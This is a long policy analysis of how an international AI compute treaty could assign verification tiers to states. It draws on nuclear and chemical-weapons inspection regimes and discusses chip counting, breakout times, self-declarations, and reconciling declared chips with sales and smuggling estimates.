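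In the 1990s, after discovering undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the IAEA began to judge each state's nuclear program as a whole. It now concentrates its checks on the quickest routes by which each state could obtain weapons material. IAEA (2014) described this as a change in how the agency uses its existing rights, with accounting for nuclear material still central.

### Chemical thresholds and caps

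The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover a much larger civilian industry. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and some of their immediate precursors. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains other toxic chemicals and precursors that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

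For Schedules 2 and 3 and for other organic chemicals, the convention's Verification Annex sets one threshold for declaring a plant site and another for routine inspections:

| Chemical | Annual amount that requires a declaration | Annual amount that permits inspection |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | More than 1 kg | More than 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | More than 100 kg | More than 1 tonne |
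| Precursors in Schedule 2 | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 amounts cover chemicals that a plant produces, processes or consumes, while the others cover only production. The unlisted chemicals matter because a plant that makes pesticides, for example, may have equipment that could also make nerve agents. The annex exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons.

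The chemical rules already have three levels of oversight. A site that makes 20 kg of BZ is open to inspection, one that makes 5 kg only has to file a declaration, and one that makes 0.5 kg has no routine duties. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals, so the inspection threshold for BZ is 20,000 times lower than the one for phosgene. A compute treaty could similarly set a lower threshold for chips in a cluster built for training than for chips scattered across offices.

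The convention also limits each site in these categories to two routine inspections a year. An inspection can last at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at the others, unless the state agrees to an extension. Schedule 2 has no annual cap per state. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals together, the annual cap per state is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared in those categories, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

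The cap does for sites roughly what the square root does for plutonium:

| Declared sites in the capped categories | Maximum inspections a year | Inspections per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 |

A state's inspections stop increasing once it has 340 declared sites. With 1,000 sites, inspectors visiting a different one each time would need 50 years to see them all. The cap protects countries with large chemical industries from a heavy burden, but a compute ladder should not copy it, because the states with the most compute would then receive the least inspection for their size.

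### Testing the analogy

The sampling formula transfers to chips most easily. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can account for them more exactly than for plutonium powder stuck in a pipe. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly replaced 1,000 with dummies. Inspectors who can recognize a dummy would need to check about 230 random chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If replacing even ten chips mattered, they would have to check more than 20,000 for the same chance.

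Counting is less useful for verifying workloads, because a prohibited training run leaves every chip in place. By contrast, a state that wants to turn safeguarded plutonium into a bomb has to remove it from the declared stock, which leaves a gap in the accounts unless the state can hide it.

A data center is more like an enrichment plant than a plutonium store because its machines can be put to different uses. A plant built to make 4% reactor fuel can also enrich uranium further, so the IAEA has to check what the machines are doing as well as how much uranium is present. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to take measurements and environmental samples. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can swab from surfaces, but a training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip, and the inspected state controls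 any ordinary computer logs.

A square-root rule also suits compute poorly, because a larger site shortens the time available to detect a violation. Suppose a treaty allowed 450 person-days of inspection a year at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the allowance grew with the square root of capacity above that. A site with a million would get 4,500 person-days, ten times the inspection for a hundred times the capacity. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days at the smaller site and about seven hours at the larger one. Continuous monitoring would therefore matter more at the larger site than the number of person-days.

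The chemical convention is the better guide for most countries because its inspectors visit ordinary civilian businesses, most of which have no connection with weapons. Data centers are similar, since most of their work is lawful and their owners have trade secrets to protect. The convention's thresholds also exempt small producers. However, its brief visits would be much less suitable for a campus that could complete a prohibited run overnight.

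Neither regime is much help in designing the top tier. The IAEA's person-day ceilings apply in full to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, instead voluntarily give the IAEA lists of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The states with the largest nuclear arsenals therefore accept some of the lightest obligations, whereas a graded system for compute would have to put the heaviest checks on the United States and China.

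The significant quantity is the hardest part of nuclear safeguards to copy for compute. The physics that determines how much plutonium a bomb needs does not change, though critics may dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. The values in the IAEA's 2001 and 2022 tables are identical. The equivalent figure for compute falls as algorithms improve. If the historical rate continues, a model that 80 H100s can train in a year today would need only about three H100s for a year three years from now, so a treaty that fixed its significant quantity at 80 H100s would soon have a threshold that was far too high.

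## How should a state's compute be measured to assign its tier?

A state's compute is probably best measured by two numbers. The first is the total capacity of the AI chips on its territory, which indicates how much compute inspectors have to track. The second is the capacity of the largest group of those chips that could work on one job, which determines the breakout time. A treaty also has to specify the unit of measurement and which state a rented or foreign-owned chip counts toward, and provide for revising its thresholds as chips and algorithms improve.

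### Counting chips and their speed

The simplest unit is the chip. A count is easy to check, because inspectors can read serial numbers and compare them with factory and customs records. But chips differ greatly in speed. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled. Under a treaty limit set in chips, counting would have captured only about two-thirds of that growth in computing power.

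A count also includes chips that are not yet installed. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. A treaty should count these idle chips because, according to Epoch AI, getting delivered chips running in a data center can take only weeks or months.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in speed between chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could check the figure by counting the chips, looking up their published speed and timing a sample. The unit is based on peak speed, which chips rarely reach in practice.

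*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines the H100-equivalent with 16-bit arithmetic instead. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise and the arithmetic faster. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Most chips speed up in the same proportion, so the choice usually doesn't change the count. But a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and is no faster at 8 would count as one H100 under the draft treaty and about half of one in an 8-bit count.

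The draft also expresses the unit in *Total Processing Performance* (TPP), a score that US export controls use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. The H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second amount to 495 trillion steps, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits, the number of steps doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays the same. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, together score 253,440.

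Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet, and a manufacturer can't change the score much by quoting a different precision. But a developer who switches a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could finish it in about half the time on the same chips, and their TPP would not change.

### Memory, networks and power

TPP measures only arithmetic speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory. NVIDIA's H20, designed to comply with US export limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. It therefore has a low TPP but is still quite good at inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching a model's numbers from memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, despite having far more memory.

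In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to the index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that measured only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

Such an adjusted unit would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling as well as the chips, and an operator could rewire a hall between visits. States would also argue about the formula, since each would prefer weights that lowered its own total. The 2023 US executive order avoided a formula by setting separate tests for speed and network bandwidth. Separate tests seem better for a treaty too, because inspectors can check each one by itself.

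Electrical power is the easiest unit to check from outside, using utility records or satellite images of cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. At 700 watts a chip, 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts. That is 40% higher than the 10 megawatts Koopmanschap and Barten use for the same number of chips, so the conversion between chips and power is uncertain even for a single well-known chip.

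Compute per megawatt also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, the largest sites gain about 40% more compute per megawatt each year. If a tier began at 100 megawatts, a state below that threshold could increase its compute by about 40% a year without using more power, and so never reach the tier.

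### The largest training run

A treaty could instead rank states by the largest training run each has completed, in FLOP. This measure comes closest to the activity the treaty restricts. Inspectors could check the reported figure against the developer's logs and the cloud company's bills, or re-run part of the training.

The drawback is that past training runs are weak evidence of what a state could do next. A government that had stockpiled a million chips and trained nothing would score zero. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. By this measure, almost every other country would be in the bottom tier, including some with very large data centers. A limit on training runs is still necessary as a rule about conduct, but it is a poor basis for assigning tiers.

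### From capacity to breakout time

Capacity matters mainly because it sets the breakout time. In general form, the earlier calculation is:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (H100-equivalents × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilization)

The table shows three sizes of training run, again assuming that chips run at 40% of peak speed. The largest, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the biggest run it lists.

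| H100-equivalents working together | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 292 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 146 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 15 days |

A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need most of a year to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, while a state with 100,000 would need only a month. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the first state could exceed it in three days and the second in seven hours. The difference in their compute would then hardly matter, because no schedule of visits could keep up with either run.

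These times depend on the assumptions. MIRI's more generous ones would cut the five years in the first row to two, and cautious treaty drafters would use the shorter time. Counting errors matter less. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would change 29 days to anywhere from 19 to 44. If tiers are a factor of ten apart, a rough count will put most states in the right tier.

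The table also assumes that all the chips are available for the forbidden run. Epoch AI reports that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. A government that wanted to use its whole national stock would have to take chips from paying customers, many of whom would notice. A breakout estimate based on the national total is therefore something of a worst case.

### Whose compute counts?

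A data center in Malaysia may belong to an American company and serve customers in a third country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish two connections a government can have to such a business, through the company's headquarters or through activity on the government's territory. In their map of the AI supply chain, Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four through its territory. Neither connection alone shows that the government is in control.

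The practical argument for counting compute by territory is that the host government can let inspectors in, cut the power or seize the chips, and a foreign owner can do little to stop it. The objection is that the host may have little say over how the chips are used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many large systems are available remotely through cloud services.

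Counting compute by ownership would assign most of it to the United States. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government has power over these companies and could demand their records. But an ownership rule could leave a country that hosts several enormous foreign-owned campuses in the bottom tier. Ownership is also hard to determine, because developers and outside investors often share it through joint ventures. A company could move chips from one state's total to another's just by selling a stake.

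Counting compute by who uses it tracks the danger most closely, since the renter is the one training the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. But rentals can change from day to day, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. A renter could also avoid a closely watched host by moving to another country, and might not have to pay much more there. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the trade in compute across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, mostly because hardware costs about the same everywhere.

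The draft treaty applies to chips and training runs within a state's "jurisdiction", but its list of definitions omits the term. An American-owned data center abroad could fall under the jurisdiction of the host country, the United States or both. Nuclear safeguards agreements are more explicit, covering peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere. A compute treaty could borrow that wording to decide who must report what, but it would still need a rule for which of a state's compute totals sets its tier.

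### Three invented states

Suppose one state hosts eight data centers of 50,000 H100-equivalents each, all owned by foreign cloud companies. A second state has one campus of 150,000 H100-equivalents, which a domestic company owns and uses. A third has 30,000 at home, in sites of 10,000 or fewer, but its companies rent another 250,000 in the first state's data centers.

| H100-equivalents | Host | Holder | Renter |
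|---|---|---|---|
| On its territory | 400,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Owned by its companies | 0 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Used by its companies | 20,000 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| Largest cluster on its territory | 50,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 |

The host state ranks first by territory, the renter by use, and the holder by both ownership and largest cluster. The ownership rule gives the strangest result, because the host scores zero even though it has more than twice as many chips on its soil as the other two combined.

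The holder's campus would need about 20 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. One of the host's data centers would need 58 days, and the renter's largest site at home would need 292. If all eight of the host's data centers could work together, they would need a week. So the host is less threatening than the holder today, but could become more threatening if its sites were better connected.

The difficult case is the renter, which could train on up to 250,000 foreign chips and finish the run in 12 days if they could all work on it together. A rule based on use would put the renter in the highest tier and send inspectors to a country with very little to inspect. Inspectors need to be in the host's buildings, where the forbidden run would take place. It makes more sense to set each state's tier by the compute on its territory and have the renter report its large foreign rentals separately. The renter's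 list and the host's list should then match.

### Estimates for real states

Public estimates of national shares differ widely, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips by owner | 71% for five companies alone | About 6% |
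| Europe 2031 | AI chips by owner, in gigawatts | – | About 11% |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | Computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. It is fairly close to the estimate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. China's figure in the second row is calculated from Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, which attributes 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips to China. That figure covers purchases through official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

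Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures power, which gives China a higher share. One likely reason is that Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The last row is from *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), which reports remarks by Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His figures probably include many ordinary servers.

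Ranking states by their largest sites gives yet another result. Only three of the world's 60 or so biggest AI data centers are in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

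Some published figures are unusable for assigning tiers. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data center company TRG Datacenters, gives the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China 400,000. Its top ten add up to nearly 80 million. Liang reports that sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents made up roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026, which implies a total of about 44 million, so the ranking must include a lot of planned capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts existing and planned clusters separately, and treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because much of China's capacity is hidden from public view.

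If Epoch AI's customs shares applied to a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 32 million, China about 4 million, and all other countries together about 8 million. The United States and China are both so far above any plausible boundary that the disagreement over China's share doesn't affect its tier. An accurate census matters much more for countries in the middle, where compute is changing fast. Europe 2031 lists announced projects totaling almost 24 gigawatts in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Many may never be built, so a treaty should ask states to declare their plans but assign tiers by the chips they have received.

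### Why a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, four or five times their proposed limit. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, a lab could train a model as good as either within that limit after about a year and a half.

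Lower-precision arithmetic shortens breakout times even if algorithms don't improve. The draft treaty's rule for counting FLOP addresses part of this problem. Developers must count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 10^24 8-bit operations count as 10^24 rather than half that. This prevents developers from fitting more training under the limit by lowering precision, but chips running 8-bit operations would still reach the limit twice as fast as they would with 16-bit operations.

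Training limits also leave out inference. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, but the draft's definition of training excludes methods that don't change the model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A state could therefore run many more copies of an equally capable model each year without adding chips. Whether that is dangerous depends on the model, but a boundary based on breakout time won't reflect the increase.

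Training across several sites especially undermines the largest-cluster measure. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods needing less communication between chips will make thresholds harder to maintain, since developers could then use smaller facilities and scattered hardware. The draft treaty's bandwidth test for what counts as one cluster becomes less useful as these methods improve. Chips networked to work together would still count as a cluster, but an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing.

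Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth in new sales has been slower recently, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so the total may not keep growing as fast. If a state has a tenth of the compute needed for the next tier and its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, it will reach that tier in less than two years.

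### Fixed, indexed and reviewed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and plan around, but it quickly becomes outdated. Grok 4 used about fifty times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the AI Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

That recommendation would raise the threshold, whereas MIRI expects to lower its own. The EU rule targets the most powerful models, and as the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary ones. A treaty against dangerous abilities has the opposite problem, because smaller and smaller runs can produce those abilities. States would have to agree on which of these purposes their tiers serve before they could agree on how to revise the thresholds.

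A threshold can be indexed so that it changes automatically, most obviously by setting it as a share of world compute. One percent is about 440,000 H100-equivalents today, and would be about 1.45 million a year from now at 3.3-fold growth. Today's 1% could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nearly seven days. Next year's 1% could train a model of the same ability in about 16 hours, because it would have 3.3 times the chips and the training would need a third of the operations. A state could therefore stay in the same tier while becoming about ten times faster at training a dangerous model.

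A share also depends on what other countries do. If a state kept the same 440,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world kept building, its share would fall from 1% to 0.3% in a year, and it might qualify for lighter checks. Calculating any share requires a world total, so a false declaration by one large state would distort every other state's tier. Shares are useful for dividing the verifying body's budget, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a state's compute is.

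Indexing the threshold to the largest training run has a different flaw. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but a treaty that capped training would also cap the index, so the threshold would depend on a limit set by the treaty itself.

Periodic review lets people weigh evidence that no formula includes. The draft treaty has the fullest review procedure. Its technical staff propose changes, and the director-general can alter training limits and cluster sizes immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority decides.

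The procedure is fast, but it does nothing if nobody proposes a change or the majority votes it down, and any state about to move up a tier has a reason to delay. A schedule that lowered the boundary automatically unless the council voted otherwise would be safer. Suppose the treaty set the boundary at a breakout time of 29 days for a reference run of 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the reference run shrank by a factor of three each year, the boundary would fall to about 33,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 11,000 after two. States that wanted to keep it higher would have to persuade the others rather than stall.

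A falling boundary would be hard on growing countries. If a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents today and its stock grows as fast as the world's, it would almost reach the boundary after one year. The factor of three is also uncertain, and progress might fall well below it if a treaty restricted research on algorithms. At each review, the council would need evidence about recent training efficiency, and states would need enough notice to prepare for inspectors.

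### Choosing the pair

If tiers depended only on a state's largest cluster, the state could lower its tier too easily. An operator could disconnect part of a campus before the annual count and reconnect it afterwards. A national total alone would count chips scattered across a thousand offices the same as chips on a single campus. A treaty could use both measures and assign the stricter of the two resulting tiers. Disconnecting part of a campus would then gain a state little, and a state with one very large campus would be placed in a strict tier even if its national total were modest. The host in the invented example would face extensive checks because of its total, and the holder because of its campus.

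Both numbers could use H100-equivalents based on TPP, with one change for chips like the H20. The MIRI paper's cluster rule already covers both memory and speed. A treaty could extend that to every chip, counting it by its TPP or its memory relative to an H100, whichever ratio is higher. An H20 would then count as about 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15. This would overstate its value for training, but it would make it harder for manufacturers to design chips that avoid being counted.

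Power draw would work better as a cross-check than as a way to assign tiers. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but draws 60 megawatts, far more than those chips need, inspectors have good reason to ask what other equipment is running there.

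## What can self-declarations establish?

A self-declaration establishes what a government is willing to put in writing about its compute. It can't show that the figures are true, but customs officers, chip makers, satellite analysts and the government's own employees may come across facts that can be compared with it. The declaration has to be detailed for this to work. A statement that a country has roughly 50,000 AI chips would be hard to disprove, but if the government lists a serial number and address for every chip, each entry can be checked separately.

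### What to declare

The register, transfer notices and training-run reports in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* are concrete examples of self-declarations. The last column of this table is illustrative.

| Item | In the MIRI draft | Records that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Register, at least every 90 days | Building permits, satellite images |
| Chip types, quantities and serial numbers | Register | Factory and customs records |
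| Connections between chips | Register | Sales of network equipment |
| Owners and main customers | Not listed | Company accounts, cloud bills |
| Transfers | Notice 14 days ahead | The other party's notice, shipping records |
| Large training runs | Report before the run starts | Records of the cloud company |

The register has no entry for owners or renters. If the ladder also required states to report their foreign rentals, the register would need both entries, or nobody could match the host's list with the renter's. The list of connections would help the verifying body work out a state's largest cluster.

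An annual report would be much less work than a 90-day register, but it would soon be out of date. If a state's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, a state that declares 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 134,000 after 90 days and 330,000 when its next annual report is due.

Transfer notices help to keep the register current, since they let the verifying body predict each new register from the last one:

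chips now = chips in the last register + arrivals − departures − certified destruction

A careless error or a clumsy lie would make the two sides of this equation unequal. Malaysia already has a rule similar to MIRI's. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice before shipping (Fortune, 2025). That is more than twice the notice MIRI asks for, but MIRI's rule also covers chips moved within a country.

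The register doesn't cover workloads, and a month-long training run could begin and end between two updates. The draft therefore provides for separate reports on training runs and lets the agency have operators declare their chips' workloads.

### What a declaration does without inspectors

The first register provides a baseline even if nobody ever visits. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips in January, and in June analysts notice a finished campus big enough for another 200,000. Because the agency has the January figure for comparison, it can ask a specific question about the campus.

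A declaration also makes concealment a violation in its own right. Other governments can accuse a state of a false declaration by showing that it had chips it didn't list. They don't need evidence of what the chips computed, which is hard to get and which they would need to accuse the state of a prohibited training run. Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations.

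A self-declaration gives investigators a claim to check against other evidence, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed a mismatch between the volume of chips Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. According to Epoch AI, the alleged shortfall is tens of thousands of chips, which may have gone to China. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating possible export violations, though the mismatch doesn't prove smuggling.

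### Why a declaration alone detects nothing

Suppose one state has 90,000 chips and another has 100,000, and both declare 90,000. The two declarations could look identical, so reading them more carefully won't reveal which is false. Inconsistent totals may expose a mistake, but a state that is lying competently will check its totals before submitting them.

The chance of detection therefore has to come from a second source. If a satellite program has a 30% chance of spotting the second state's hidden building within a year, the declaration and the satellites together also have about a 30% chance. The declaration is still necessary, because without it the analysts couldn't tell that the building was undeclared. For much the same reason, the IAEA draws no safeguards conclusion for states that still have the original Small Quantities Protocol.

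### Checking declarations against sales

For most chips, the best second source is probably the manufacturer. A verifying body could add up all the registers and compare the total with production:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips declared − makers' stock and chips in transit − chips destroyed

The MIRI draft would have the agency track new chips from fabrication to installation, so the number of unaccounted-for chips should stop growing once the treaty is in operation. Chips sold before then are harder to account for, because the agency would have to reconstruct their movements from commercial records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, states need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The first declaration therefore deserves the closest scrutiny.

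Commercial records often show who paid for a chip but not where it went. NVIDIA billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior official there said that chips shipped to the country accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue (Fortune, March 2025). A verifying body that relied on invoices would have greatly overestimated the number of chips in Singapore.

Financial records can also support a declaration. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, told American securities regulators that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, and it disclosed its power capacity for each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the size of CoreWeave's fleet, then calculated that the chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The match is reassuring, although CoreWeave supplied both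 the chip and power figures and the revenue figure.

### Tracing 20 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's ownership dataset, which runs to the end of 2025, is the closest thing so far to a worldwide reconciliation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

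Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the totals match the H100-equivalent totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The difference matters for a register of serial numbers. At the end of 2025, for example, CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips, which count as 852,000 H100-equivalents.

The 15.7 million appears to cover seven companies. The five largest American owners held 71% of the overall total, or about 14.3 million, and CoreWeave and xAI account for roughly the other 1.4 million. Epoch AI estimated these holdings indirectly rather than by tracking individual chips. NVIDIA has disclosed that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon,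 and infers much of China's total from sales of chips that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market.

Knowing who owns the compute also does little to establish where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, although its search covered only large sites. A treaty register would have to supply addresses for the rest.

No newer breakdown by owner seems to exist, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. The world total was probably around 44 million by July. If the unlisted owners' share has stayed the same, they now hold about 7 million.

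### What the remainder means

A chip without a named owner in a public dataset isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the remaining NVIDIA compute. Government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories also own some. Tesla, for instance, disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents to investors.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the bound is shaky. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error about as large as the bound itself. It had failed to subtract Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Even if the bound is right, it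 offers little reassurance, since a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

Delays can produce an even larger gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. A verifying body that compared sales with working chips would therefore find 4 to 8 million missing even if nobody had cheated. This is another reason for registers to include chips that are not yet installed. Under the MIRI draft, part of the gap would be permanent, because owners of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would not have to declare them.

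Some of the remainder reflects evasion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its smuggling estimate partly on indictments and investigative reporting, which indicate that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes that most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, the buyers that the ownership data covers worst. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equals about a fifth of the 3.36 million with unlisted owners.

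So an unexplained remainder is a reason to question the sellers first, and then the states where the chips were last traced. It doesn't show that a secret data center exists or where one would be. A remainder of zero wouldn't prove compliance either. A registered chip could have left the building, which only a physical count would reveal, or it could be where the state says but running a prohibited job.

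### Company accounts of compute use

Companies could help with that last problem by declaring what their chips do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out in detail the kind of disclosure that Lifland recommends. They aim to verify that AI companies have slowed down by moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses.

Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so a company with 100,000 chips would have to account for 33.6 million GPU-hours every two weeks. For a research job, the entry would include the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. For a job that serves a customer, it would include the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trains on the results.

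The company would then convert the hours to a common unit and sort them by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. The most important category is "capabilities" work, which is anything that helps make models more capable, such as training them, testing new algorithms or generating training data. Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define precisely. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, capabilities research accounts for 64% of compute, serving customers for 19% and idle chips for 7%, with smaller shares for safeguards and other research. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training.

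The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capabilities category. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive and board who had to vouch for the figures would do a lot of checking themselves.

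Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is a projection from the audits' proposed design, and no one has measured the error rate in practice.

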